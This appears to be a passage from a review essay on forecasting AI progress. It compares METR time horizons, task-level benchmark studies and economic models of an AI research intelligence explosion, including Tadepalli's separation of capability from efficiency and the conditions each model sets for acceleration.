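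METR's comparison can't separate these cases because it follows the best systems over time, while training methods and compute were both changing. It does suggest that domains differ more clearly in level than in growth rate, at least for work done on a computer. Still, doubling times of "2 to 6 months" cover a wide range. Over two years, a horizon that doubles every two months grows 4,096-fold, and one that doubles every six months grows 16-fold. If those differences were real and lasted, the ratio between the two horizons would change by a factor of 256.

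The differences in time horizon between domains may not be real. METR calls each benchmark's result fairly noisy. It had to assume a β of 0.6 for benchmarks that published only an overall score, and for many it had to estimate how long the tasks take people. Benchmarks may also favour kinds of work where researchers expect progress soon. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. It had only one domain with short horizons, so it couldn't tell whether such domains usually catch up.

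The time a task takes people can be a misleading guide to how hard it is for AI systems, as computer use shows. Epoch AI reported that people solved about 73% of the tasks in OSWorld, a benchmark of simple computer work, in a median time of 112 seconds. The best AI systems at the time solved a little over 40%, although they could already do some software tasks that take people an hour. OSWorld's creators traced 75% of the failures they examined to inaccurate mouse clicks, so more accurate clicking could have lowered the thresholds for many of these tasks at once.

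*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's latest update, adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), AI systems did worse on work that needs judgement than on coding. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful. The systems were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

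Reinforcement learning is a plausible reason to expect the order to change. It has driven much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, but developers find it harder to use where success is vague or slow to appear. It would therefore lower the thresholds for checkable tasks relative to the others. But tasks that need judgement could have been near the top of a fixed order all along. To tell which explanation is right, METR would need to repeat the same tasks on later systems, because a single round of results isn't enough.

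Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that growth rates already differ. He reports that the 80% horizon on real work inside OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's trend predict. Four months is short, and staff may hand over messier work as the systems improve, which would hide some of the progress. His figures give reason to doubt that benchmark growth carries over to everyday research, but they are not yet good evidence of how fast the gap between the two is growing.

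### Ordinary work tasks

Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, tested a much wider range of work. They took more than 6,000 text-based tasks from a US government list of what people do in their jobs, gave examples of them to 41 language models, and collected over 60,000 evaluations from workers with relevant experience. They counted an answer as a success if a manager would accept it without edits.

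Task length mattered far less to AI success rates than in METR's data. A task ten times as long had a success rate only about 6.6 percentage points lower, and when Mertens and colleagues fitted the same kind of curve to METR's results, it was four times as steep. In about half of the 22 job families, they found no clear relationship between length and success. The time a task takes a human is therefore a poor guide to how difficult it is for AI in much of the economy.

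This also makes horizons hard to compare across domains. Mertens and colleagues found that the length of task these models could do at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, a shorter doubling time than METR's. But on such a flat curve, doubling the task length changes the success rate by only about two percentage points, whereas on METR's curve it can change it by almost 15. Mertens and colleagues prefer to measure progress by the success rate, which rose by 8 to 10 percentage points a year.

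Their results give some support to the idea that AI systems master tasks in a stable order. Models from 2025 did better than those from 2023 and 2024 by similar amounts on short and long tasks, and the improvement was broadly similar across job families, with a few exceptions. If developers had greatly changed the order in which models master tasks, some families should have improved much more than others.

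Models with more than 100 billion parameters did better than smaller ones mainly on short tasks, and their advantage shrank as tasks got longer. This pattern remained when Mertens and colleagues accounted for release date. An older large model and a newer small one could therefore have the same average success rate but be good at different tasks, which a single number can't represent. But a thousandfold increase in task length reduces the larger models' advantage by only six or seven percentage points.

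This is an imperfect test of effective compute. Parameter count is only one component of training compute, and newer models may have had more compute as well as better algorithms. The sample also leaves out the tasks that AI systems seem most likely to master in a different order. Mertens and colleagues kept only tasks where GPT-4 judged that a language model could cut the time required by at least 10%, and they put all the necessary information into the prompt. They excluded purely physical work and work that requires opening files or long exchanges with other people.

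### One score for many benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses the method of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which puts the capability of systems and the difficulty of benchmarks on the same scale. For each benchmark, Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve that converts an ECI value into an expected score. If the curve is steep, scores rise from low to high within a small range of ECI values.

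If all AI systems mastered tasks in the same order, every benchmark would rank them the same way, apart from ties and chance. Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of them, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. If scores roughly follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.73 means two benchmarks put the same system ahead for about 77% of pairs of systems.

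These correlations exaggerate how much the overall level reveals about systems of the same age. As Epoch AI points out, models released years apart differ on almost any task, so including both old and new ones raises the correlation. Epoch AI also calculates the index from the benchmarks, which partly explains why it correlates strongly with nearly all of them. The index is also imprecise for recent models. The score of OpenAI's best model rose about ten points between December 2024 and December 2025, from 142 to 152, but the confidence interval for the later model, GPT-5.2, was eight points wide.

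Comparing two systems of the same age is a stricter test. Journal du Net's *Code, bureautique, recherche* compared Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026.

| Test | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Overall index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models | 58 | 53 |
| Operating a computer | 81.8% | 73.5% |
| Expert reasoning | 67.7% | 57.2% |
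| Scientific research | 58.7% | 64.6% |
| Automating business processes | 40% | 41.4% |

Some of these gaps, particularly the small one in business processes, may be due to chance or to differences in how the companies ran the tests. But Claude Opus 5.5 leads by eight points in operating a computer and GPT-6 Astra leads by six in scientific research, which is hard to reconcile with a strict common order.

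Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looked for such differences across many systems using principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of scores on which systems differ most. One large component corresponded to general capability. A second, the "Claudiness" of the title, named after Anthropic's Claude models, was only borderline significant, little larger than components from random data. Systems that scored high on it were good at agentic tasks, which take many steps with tools, but bad at vision and perhaps at mathematics.

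A forecaster could use this second number to distinguish two systems with the same overall score but different strengths in agentic work and vision. It would add very little to predictions of the general advance of AI. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* also found patterns in its prediction errors for individual benchmarks, so the single score leaves out something systematic.

The number of components depends on which tests researchers include. The *ADELE technical blog* mentions one study that found three factors underlying language models' results and another that found only one. If few benchmarks test physical work or judgement over months, the analysis can't reveal a separate component for those abilities. One dominant component therefore shows that performance on existing benchmarks tends to rise together, but not that AI systems master all the tasks in an economy in a common order.

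### Unevenness compared with people

Researchers at Google DeepMind have proposed a direct measure of uneven ability, which they call jaggedness. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, first calculate how far a system's result on each task lies above or below the human average, in standard deviations of human performance. They cap extreme values, for instance at three. The jaggedness index J is the standard deviation of these results across tasks:

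J = √[average over tasks of (z − z̄)²]

where z is the capped result on a task and z̄ is the average of z over all tasks. A system that is equally far above or below people at everything has a J of zero.

Their worked example has only two tasks and is meant to illustrate the method. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.99 in mathematics and −1.02 in visual reasoning, which gives a J of 1.50. Gemini 3 Pro scored 2.29 and 0.47, which gives a J of 0.91. The later model was less jagged because it improved more at its weaker task. Part of that difference in improvement was inevitable, since the mathematics test has 15 questions and a perfect score would give only 2.50.

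J measures how far AI's strengths differ from people's, and that difference can be any size even if all AI systems master tasks in the same order. J can also stay the same when the order changes. A system that scores 2 in mathematics and −1 in vision has the same average and the same J as one that scores −1 in mathematics and 2 in vision. To test the forecasting models' assumption of a common order, researchers would have to compare the full profiles that J summarises.

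### Whether an order on average is enough

Even with these exceptions, a forecaster might argue that a model of the whole economy needs only the total share of tasks that AI can do. If Claude is unexpectedly good at some tasks and bad at others, the errors should largely cancel out. Employers can also use different systems for different jobs, so a task counts as automatable if any available system can do it. Differences between systems then matter much less than changes over time in the order in which AI masters tasks.

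The reply works well for exceptions that are independent. If an economy has 1,000 equally valuable tasks and AI has an even chance of being able to do each one, the automated share will typically be within about 1.6 percentage points of 50%. But if the tasks form ten equal groups, and AI can do either all or none of the tasks in each group, the share will typically be within about 16 points of 50%. The evidence suggests something between these extremes. Mertens and colleagues found broadly similar progress across job families, while METR found large differences between domains in AI's level of ability and much slower progress in driving.

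An accurate total is also not enough for takeoff forecasts, because they depend on AI research tasks in particular. AI that can do 50% of tasks across the economy might be able to do either 20% or 80% of those in research. If AI labour only keeps pace with human labour, as in the simplest case of Davidson's production function, automating 20% of research tasks raises research effort 1.25-fold, and automating 80% raises it fivefold. Davidson keeps the research thresholds fixed relative to those for the rest of the economy, but they are among the most likely to shift independently, because developers have strong commercial reasons to train AI on coding and research before most other work.

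## Models that separate what AI can do from how cheaply it does it

How much research AI will do depends on both which research tasks it can perform and how cheaply developers can run it. In October 2026, Tadepalli, of the research organisation GovAI, built a model that measures these two factors separately. In his model, a software intelligence explosion requires both to improve quickly.

### How the standard model counts researchers

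Tadepalli objects to a model from growth economics that adds up all research labour in units of efficiency. In this model, a researcher who is half as productive as a colleague counts for half as much, so two such researchers can replace that colleague. Tadepalli finds it implausible that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models, as the model implies. The same arithmetic implies that enough copies of a weak AI system could replace a far more capable one.

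Two accounts from 2025 rely on this model, and both start from AI that can already do all AI research. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson compare the pace of software progress with the growth of research effort, which they estimate from the number of human researchers. Their ratio, r, is the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Once AI does all the research, progress accelerates without new chips if r exceeds one, because each doubling of effort then yields more than enough AI researchers for the next doubling.

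Eth and Davidson think r probably exceeds one, and Tadepalli gives their range as 1 to 4. He lists Davidson and Houlden's central estimate, from computer vision, as 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. If researchers never duplicate each other's work, each doubling of efficiency speeds up progress by 41% when r is 2 and by 12% when r is 1.2, but slows it by 16% when r is 0.8.

Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes the same inference from past growth rates as conventional. Tadepalli's objection to this inference is much stronger before AI can do every task as well as a person, because extra copies of an AI system can't do tasks that the system itself can't do. After that point, only the number of AI researchers remains to be counted.

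### Two conditions for an explosion

Tadepalli divides AI research into many tasks that can only partly substitute for one another. Capability, called x here as in the earlier models, is the share of these tasks that AI can perform. Efficiency is the output that one unit of inference compute produces on an automated task. Multiplying efficiency by the stock of inference compute gives the amount of AI labour, X, measured in human researchers. Tadepalli calls X effective compute, but unlike effective compute in the earlier models, it measures only how much work AI can do, not which tasks it can perform.

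Both capability and efficiency depend on the level of AI technology, A:

1 − x = A^(−μ)

efficiency = c × A^η

The first equation has the same form as Korinek and Suh's thick tail, so people always keep some tasks. The number of human researchers, L, and the stock of chips are fixed. Research output, R, comes from Korinek and Suh's production function, with AI labour in place of capital. It then improves the technology according to the usual growth law:

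growth rate of A = θ × R^λ × A^(−φ)

Research output can't exceed the total amount of labour, L + X. It also can't exceed L/(1−x)^(1/(1−s)), where s is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. This second limit is the most that human labour would allow if AI labour were unlimited. The table below sets human labour at 1 and uses Tadepalli's central value for s, 0.61.

| AI labour | Share of tasks AI can do | Ceiling from total labour | Ceiling from human tasks | Research output |
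|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 11 | 5.9 | 4.3 |
| 1,000 | 50% | 1,001 | 5.9 | 5.8 |
| 10 | 90% | 11 | 367 | 11.0 |
| 1,000 | 90% | 1,001 | 367 | 207 |

A hundredfold gain in efficiency raises research output by only about a third if AI can still do just half the tasks, because the people doing the other half soon become the bottleneck. Raising the automated share to 90% without efficiency gains helps more, but output then stops at 11 because developers are spreading the same amount of AI labour over more tasks. Tadepalli compares efficiency gains to population growth among AI researchers. Without those gains, the population stays the same size while new ideas get harder to find.

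As A rises, research output eventually grows in proportion to A^η or A^(μ/(1−s)), whichever grows more slowly. Substituting each into the growth law gives the two conditions for lasting acceleration:

efficiency returns = λ × η/φ > 1

capability returns = λ × μ/((1−s) × φ) > 1

The first, the efficiency condition, is Eth and Davidson's r > 1 applied to the cost of running AI. The second arises because, in the model, people never hand over the last tasks to AI. If the hardest research task had a finite threshold, AI would eventually reach it, the ceiling from human tasks would disappear, and only the efficiency condition would remain. Tadepalli accepts that his model is unsuited to fully automated research, which some experts expect within a few years.

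A very large temporary acceleration is also possible if the second condition fails. If AI never learns to do the last 5% of research tasks and s is 0.61, research output could still rise more than 2,000-fold before the tasks left to humans prevented further growth. With Jones and Tonetti's elasticity of 0.3, the limit would be about 70-fold.

### From task lengths to a share of research

Nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks showing which ones AI can do. Anthropic sorted its own research and development work into 378 categories and rated how far AI had automated each, but published only totals. Tadepalli therefore estimates capability from METR's time horizon. He assumes AI can do every research task shorter than its horizon and none longer, and weights each task by the hours it takes a person.

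He also needs to know how research hours divide between short and long tasks. He assumes that above four hours the lengths have a Pareto tail:

share of hours in tasks longer than T = constant × T^(−k)

The tail index, k, determines how quickly tasks become rarer as they get longer. When the horizon doubles, the share of work left to people falls to 2^(−k) times its previous value. Tadepalli estimates k at 1.31, so each doubling automates about 60% of the remaining work. If people were doing half the work, three doublings would reduce their share to 20%, then 8%, then 3%.

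Part of the past growth in horizons came from larger training runs, which wouldn't be possible in an explosion on a fixed stock of chips. So Tadepalli counts only the 46% of that growth that he attributes to software. If horizons double every 131 days, as METR found they have since 2023, software alone would shrink the human share by about 69% a year.

The evidence for the tail is limited. Tadepalli starts with 96 METR tasks that people have completed under timed conditions, but only 15 took longer than four hours, and the longest took 18.5. METR estimates that 31 of its tasks take eight hours or more, but only five of those have measured times. The estimated tail index also depends on where the tail begins. It is 0.52 for tasks longer than one hour, 0.73 above two hours and 1.31 above four, whereas a true Pareto tail would have the same index throughout. This rise could result from a test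 suite with too few long tasks, and METR's research-engineering tasks have an eight-hour limit.

METR also chose these tasks to test AI systems, so their lengths may not match how researchers spend their time. The suite includes no projects that take months. If long tasks make up more of real research than of METR's suite, k is lower and automation is slower than Tadepalli calculates. With k at 0.52, the elasticity at 0.3 and everything else at his central values, the capability returns fall from 3.45 to about 0.8, which is too low for an explosion.

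### Why efficiency looks like the tighter limit

To apply the two conditions, Tadepalli assumes that research effort and technology each grew at a steady rate over the period behind his data. Each return is then a ratio of growth rates:

efficiency returns = growth of efficiency/growth of research effort

capability returns = k × growth of horizon from software/((1−s) × growth of research effort)

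These are logarithmic growth rates, but the table gives them as yearly multiples.

| Input | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 2.5-fold a year | 1.5 to 7.5 |
| Research staff at leading laboratories | 2.4-fold a year | 1.9 to 3.2 |
| Time horizon | 6.9-fold a year | 4.8 to 11 |
| Software's share of horizon growth | 0.46 | 0.31 to 0.71 |
| Tail index, k | 1.31 | 0.52 to 1.87 |
| Elasticity of substitution, s | 0.61 | 0 to 0.83 |

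To estimate efficiency, Tadepalli gives half the weight to the falling cost of running models at a fixed score and divides the rest among three estimates of training efficiency. He then randomly draws all six inputs 200,000 times.

| Result | Central value | 95% interval | Share of draws above one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
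| Lower of the two | 1.07 | 0.44 to 2.21 | 49% |

Capability and efficiency both improve fast enough for an explosion in 49% of draws, so looking at either one alone would make an explosion seem more likely. Only capability improves fast enough in 37% of draws, and only efficiency does in 7%. Efficiency returns are lower than capability returns in 80% of draws.

The 49% is the share of draws that meet both conditions when the inputs come from ranges Tadepalli chose to cover the published evidence. He warns against reading it as the probability of an explosion. Other reasonable ranges would give a different share, none of the draws allows for the model itself being wrong, and the data describe past AI development, when people did most of the research. Efficiency returns are also centred so close to one that about half the draws will fall on each side of one almost automatically.

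That central value depends heavily on what Tadepalli counts. He considers inference efficiency the right quantity to measure, and his estimate for it alone would give returns of 1.36. Counting the compute used for experiments as research effort would reduce the returns from 1.07 to 0.80. Dividing by the growth of research and engineering staff across the whole sector, about 23% a year, would raise them above four, though that count includes many people far from the leading laboratories. The periods also differ, since his staff figures start in late 2022 and his inference figures in April 2024, while the training estimates cover about a decade.

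Tadepalli advises policymakers who want to prevent an explosion to limit efficiency. In his model, keeping efficiency returns at or below one would prevent one, however fast capability improved. At his central estimate, this means lowering efficiency returns by only about 6%. Slowing capability improvements would not change the eventual acceleration unless capability returns fell below efficiency returns.

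This advice concerns the long run. In the earlier example, with AI labour at ten times human labour and half the tasks automated, research gains far more from automating more tasks than from cheaper AI. A regulator there who wanted to slow progress over the next year or two would do better to slow capability. If AI labour were still scarce compared with human labour, efficiency would matter more. A cap set at 6% would also be risky because the 95% interval for the returns runs from 0.45 to 2.52.

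### What the two margins still have in common

Capability and efficiency both depend on the single technology level A, so one determines the other. At Tadepalli's central estimates, every doubling of efficiency comes with a 58% fall in the share of research left to people, whatever caused the improvement. This doesn't fit distillation, which mostly makes existing abilities cheaper, or training that teaches a system a new kind of task without making it cheaper to run. The model also can't represent how a laboratory would respond to a cap on efficiency, such as by moving its researchers to capability work.

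Tadepalli also keeps a fixed order of tasks, determined by task length alone. Results from Mertens and colleagues suggest that length is often a poor guide to how hard a task is for AI. If some short research tasks require judgement that AI lacks, a longer horizon won't automate them, and the human share will shrink more slowly than the Pareto tail implies. The choice of a 50% success rate for the horizon matters less, because only the horizon's growth rate enters the formula and, as Tadepalli points out, horizons at 50% and 80% success have doubled at the same pace.

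The model also treats an AI that performs a task brilliantly as equivalent to one that performs it adequately at lower cost. Enough mediocre work can therefore still replace excellent work within a single task, which was the original complaint about Radford and the students. Tadepalli acknowledges this and finds the assumption easier to accept for one task than for research as a whole. The assumption is reasonable for writing test code but much less so for choosing a research direction, where even a large number of poor suggestions may be less useful than a single good one.

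For the same reason, the model leaves out an explosion driven by superhuman research taste, which is central to the AI Futures Project's forecasts. If an AI chose experiments better than any person, the model would treat it only as more efficient at that task. Tadepalli's data would also not capture most of the improvement, because he measures efficiency by how much the cost of reaching a fixed score falls.

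### Research that needs chips for experiments

Tadepalli's model counts the compute that runs AI researchers but leaves out the compute they need to test their ideas. This omission is large. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its 2024 research and development compute on experiments and 10% on final training runs.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used changes in the relative price of research labour and compute to estimate how easily labour can replace compute. The elasticity of substitution is 2.58 (standard error 0.34) when they count all research compute, but −0.10 (standard error 0.18), effectively zero, when they count only experiments at the scale of the leading models.

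With an elasticity of 2.58, cheap AI labour could keep raising research output even if the compute for experiments never grew, whereas an elasticity of zero means that researchers and experiments are useful only in fixed proportions, so additional AI researchers would soon have no experiments to run. Which result is right depends on whether small experiments reliably predict the results of large training runs. Scale-dependent algorithms make this less likely, because an idea that works only in a large run may look useless in a small one.

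*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calls these findings inconclusive. Tadepalli uses them to help set the range for s, although they concern a different kind of compute and of substitution. Widening that range can't represent a shortage of experiments. If experiments were strictly necessary and the stock of chips were fixed, greater capability or efficiency would not sustain an explosion unless better algorithms also made experiments need less compute or yield more information.

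### Easy discoveries and deep ones

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare possible improvements in algorithms to apples on a tree. People can reach all the apples but pick them slowly, while AI agents pick much faster but can reach only the lower ones. The model therefore represents the state of knowledge with two quantities, the number of apples left within the agents' reach and the number left above it. Most models track only how good the algorithms are, regardless of how researchers improved them.

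If agents can reach a share z of the apples, the share still on the tree is

z × e^(−p×H − q×G) + (1−z) × e^(−p×H)

where H and G are the amounts spent on people and agents, and p and q are the rates at which each finds apples. Suppose agents can reach half the tree and pick ten times as fast as people for the same money (z = 0.5, p = 1, q = 10).

| Total spending | Apples left, people only | Apples left, agents only | Apples left, best combination |
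|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 82% | 57% | 57% |
| 1 | 37% | 50% | 25% |
| 2 | 14% | 50% | 9% |

Agents are ahead of human researchers at first, but people overtake them. Doubling the number of agents doesn't double the work they get done, because they all pursue the same easy discoveries. The best plan is to spend the first 0.22 on agents and everything after that on people. Once the agents have made the discoveries within their reach, human researchers continue at the same proportional pace as before. A new generation of AI therefore brings a jump in progress, whereas the standard models predict a lasting increase in speed.

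Cunningham and Shetty cite the public contest to train a GPT-2-level model as quickly as possible. Over 77 records, contestants cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.4. A new optimiser from human researchers reduced it by 21%, while two improvements from AI saved about 1% each. In another project, an agent tried about 700 changes over two days, kept about 20, and reduced training time by roughly 11%. Cunningham and Shetty value an agent's work in March 2026 at about a week of professional labour in one passage and about a month in another.

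The prediction of jumps is hard to test. Cunningham and Shetty still expect overall progress to look smooth, because companies release models often and human discoveries give agents new improvements to make. Their examples also predate mid-2026 systems. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* reports a comparison by Anthropic in which Claude Mythos Preview made better AI research decisions than people 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for Claude models from 2025. If that holds in ordinary research, agents' reach is rising quickly.

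The model becomes recursive when apples make the next generation of agents taller. Suppose each additional apple raises the next generation's reach by b, and f is the density of apples at the current reach. An increase of one unit in reach yields f more apples, which raise the next generation's reach by b × f. Without further human effort, progress therefore sustains itself if

b × f > 1

If b × f is 1.2, each generation gains 20% more height than the last. If the apples thin out and the product falls to 0.8, the gains shrink. By the model's own equations, though, the density should count only apples that people haven't picked. If people have picked a share h of the apples within human reach, the condition becomes b × f × (1−h) > 1, which is harder to meet. Cunningham and Shetty's stated condition omits the (1−h) factor. People have been picking apples in AI research for many years, so the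 difference could be large.

Cunningham and Shetty separate easy discoveries from deep ones but assume that AI labour is abundant. Tadepalli points out that this leaves out efficiency, the limit he considers most likely to prevent an explosion. His own model includes efficiency but doesn't separate easy discoveries from deep ones, since it treats all improvements in technology as alike and its agents never run out of ones they can find.

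### Research ability and general ability

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, whose lead author is also Cunningham, first treats capability as one quantity and then divides it into narrow capability, which helps to improve algorithms, and broad capability, which raises economic output. The basic condition for acceleration is

a + b × c > 1

where a is the percentage increase in algorithmic progress that comes directly from algorithms being 1% better, b is the increase that comes from AI being 1% more capable, and c is the percentage by which 1% better algorithms raise capability. Existing discoveries usually make new ones harder, so a is below one, and the path through AI capability must make up the difference.

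When a model has two kinds of capability, this condition depends only on the narrow kind, so AI could rapidly get better at improving algorithms while its usefulness elsewhere grew slowly. For broad capability to accelerate too, the formula needs a third term, which measures how much the benefit of better algorithms to broad capability changes as algorithms improve. Suppose the terms above add up to 1.2, but each 1% improvement in algorithms makes further improvements 0.3% less effective at raising broad capability. The total falls to 0.9, so progress in broad capability slows even though progress in algorithms accelerates. According to the paper, a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term, in fields such as software and mathematics where a program can check the answer.

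Acceleration may also be temporary because AI helps with only some kinds of algorithm. If a training process has two necessary steps that each use half the compute, and AI makes one a hundred times as efficient but leaves the other unchanged, the whole process becomes only about twice as efficient. Progress is fast while the improving step still uses a large share of the compute, and then it stalls. The paper calls this temporary acceleration a growth spurt.

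To test the basic condition, the paper measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index. A 2.7-fold increase in training compute has historically added about 6.5 points, and the paper assumes that a 2.7-fold improvement in algorithms does the same. It also estimates that algorithms have improved threefold a year, about as fast as research effort has grown. The loop can then keep accelerating only if each additional point raises research effort by at least 15%.

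In the paper's best comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet from February 2025, when the evidence for any speedup in engineering was inconclusive. Anthropic's staff have since reported a fourfold gain in productivity, or about 9% per point, compounded, which is probably too high. Reaching the threshold over the same 16 points would have required a roughly tenfold gain.

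The 9% is an average over more than a year, so the most recent points may have been worth more, and the paper says the effect is probably growing. The calculation also assumes that better algorithms simply multiply compute, though the paper acknowledges evidence that their benefit depends on the size of the training run. Two of its authors, in a note for METR (2026), call the calibration "very loose". They say the most uncertain link is the effect of capability on algorithmic progress, and that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

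This result and Tadepalli's, which is almost evenly balanced, describe different stages, so they need not conflict. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* examines whether the loop is strong enough for an explosion now, while Tadepalli examines whether it would be strong enough after AI labour had become abundant and people did only a small share of the work. In his model too, efficiency gains add little to research while AI labour is scarce compared with human labour. The loop could therefore be too weak today and still lead to an explosion later.

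### Feedback between sectors

Tadepalli holds the stock of chips fixed. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) replaces the single technology level with a separate level for each sector of the economy. Research in one sector can raise productivity in others, as when better chips speed up software research. Higher output also funds more research. In the model, growth becomes explosive when these technological and economic feedback loops together overcome the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

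For example, suppose a 1% improvement in either software or chips increases that technology's own yearly progress by 0.6% and the other's by 0.5%. Neither could sustain an acceleration alone, because 0.6 is below one. But if both improve by 1%, yearly progress in each rises by 1.1%, and growth accelerates. With more sectors, economists put all these effects in a matrix and calculate its largest eigenvalue, which measures how strongly the whole system feeds back into itself. Growth accelerates if this eigenvalue exceeds one.

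This makes explosive growth possible even if Tadepalli's efficiency condition fails, because he counts only feedback through software. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* puts the odds of each loop sustaining acceleration by itself at roughly 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. These odds rest on qualitative arguments and on mathematical work that was still to come, so the similarity between the software figure and Tadepalli's 49% doesn't independently confirm either.

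In one simulation by Davidson and colleagues, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere lead to infinite growth within six years. They explain in their World Commerce Review column, *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, that the basic model uses an elasticity of one between tasks. This rules out the human bottleneck behind Tadepalli's capability condition. Davidson and colleagues consider such bottlenecks important, but find that automating new tasks fast enough can offset them. Tadepalli reaches a similar conclusion, since his condition requires the human share of research to shrink quickly enough.

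The column notes that when the feedback is only slightly stronger than the threshold, as it is with Tadepalli's efficiency returns of 1.07, growth may take many decades to become explosive. In his model, any lasting acceleration also takes technology to infinity at a finite date. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) disputes this, arguing that technology can reach infinity at a finite date only if the time for an improvement to go round the feedback loop, from one generation of AI to the next, shrinks rapidly towards zero. If training and testing a new system always takes at least a few weeks, progress could still grow faster than exponentially, but it would not become infinite at any finite date.

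## What changes when the single number is replaced by several

Tadepalli separates capability from efficiency, but a single technology level still determines both. Most of the other models also combine every kind of progress into one quantity before calculating a share of tasks. The table lists each model's quantity, the differences it leaves out, and the result that would change most if those differences mattered.

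| Model | Single quantity | Threshold distribution | What the number absorbs | Result most exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | Effective compute of the largest training run | 20% of tasks at 10^32 FLOP, 100% at 10^36; a formula sets the rest | New training techniques; differences between kinds of task | Median takeoff of three years |
| Korinek and Suh | An automation index with constant growth | Bounded, or with a thick tail | Physical and cognitive difficulty | The date when wages collapse |
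| *GATE* | Training compute with a fixed bonus for inference | A straight line from 10% to 100% on a logarithmic scale | Cheaper running and new abilities; office and manual work | Growth of over 20% a year at 30% automation |
| AI Futures Project | Effective compute | One curve for coding, another for research taste | Training data; the balance between coding and taste | Time from automated coder to superintelligence |
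| Jones and Tonetti | A stock of ideas | How far machines start behind people on each task | Differences in how fast machines improve at each task | Growth before full automation |
| Tadepalli | One technology level | A thick tail in task length | Techniques that improve only capability or only efficiency | The advice to limit efficiency |

In the summary on Open Philanthropy's website, Davidson acknowledges that economic tasks vary "along many dimensions", and he allows for this with a wider effective FLOP gap. In his full *Takeoff speeds report*, he says he knows of no straightforward way to measure the collective capabilities of all AI systems across all cognitive tasks. Whether a wider gap can adequately replace several dimensions depends on what makes AI's skills improve.

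### How many skills fit into one distribution

The existence of many skills is not, by itself, an objection to a single number. Suppose that negotiating a contract takes reading, arithmetic and an understanding of people, and that AI reaches the necessary level of these skills at 10^27, 10^28 and 10^31 effective FLOP. AI can then negotiate the contract at 10^31, when the last of the three skills is good enough. In general, if c(i,j) is the effective compute at which AI has enough of skill j for task i, the task's threshold is

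c(i) = the largest of c(i,1), c(i,2), ..., c(i,n)

If every skill rises with effective compute and more skill never makes a task harder, each task has one level of effective compute above which AI can do it. Together these thresholds form an ordinary threshold distribution, which describes the many-skill case exactly. This holds for any number of skills, whether or not tasks that demand a lot of one skill also demand a lot of another, and even if strength in one skill can make up for weakness in another.

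The condition that matters is that effective compute alone determines every skill. Imagine a graph with one axis for each skill. If effective compute determines them all, AI moves along a single line through this graph as compute grows, and one number is enough to locate it. If the skills also depend on something else, two systems with the same effective compute can be in different places. This can happen in three ways:

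- some skills depend more on chips and others more on algorithms;
- developers choose to train some skills and neglect others;
- some skills benefit more than others when a system runs for longer.

*Bounded by Risk, Not Capability* (2026) applies the weakest-skill rule outside the compute models, to a US government database that breaks occupations into tasks and tasks into work activities. Each activity has an automation score between 0 and 1, and a task gets the lowest score among its activities. If four of a task's five activities score 1 and the fifth scores 0, the task scores 0, whereas an average would give 0.8. To get a takeoff length from this rule, a modeller would also need to know how fast each activity's score rises.

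Taking the minimum may still overestimate AI's chance of completing a task, because the paper describes its scores as probabilities. If a task has five activities, each with a 90% chance of success, and their failures are independent, AI completes the whole task only 59% of the time. The minimum gives 90%, which is right only if the activities tend to succeed or fail together.

The number of skills a task requires also depends on how finely the modeller divides the work. Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* treats tasks as the smallest subtasks, so that AI never does only part of one, and Korinek and Suh's tasks are similarly small. Tasks this small may need only one or two skills each. The elasticity of substitution then captures the dependence between different kinds of work and determines how much the unautomated subtasks hold back output. A modeller who uses very small tasks and also assumes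 that each one needs many skills may partly double-count the same bottleneck.

### When the skills improve together, and when they don't

Suppose every task needs two skills, and the thresholds for each skill are spread evenly across four OOMs of effective compute. Let t be the number of OOMs by which effective compute exceeds the lowest threshold. In the simplest case, each task's two thresholds are equal. The automated share is then t/4, and going from 20% to 100% takes 3.2 OOMs.

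If the two thresholds are independent and AI needs to pass both, the share is (t/4)^2. AI reaches 20% later, at 1.8 OOMs, but still reaches 100% at four, so the gap shrinks to 2.2 OOMs. If one skill also improves half as fast, AI needs eight OOMs to master it fully. The share is then (t/4) × (t/8) until AI masters the faster skill, and t/8 after that, which widens the gap to 5.5 OOMs.

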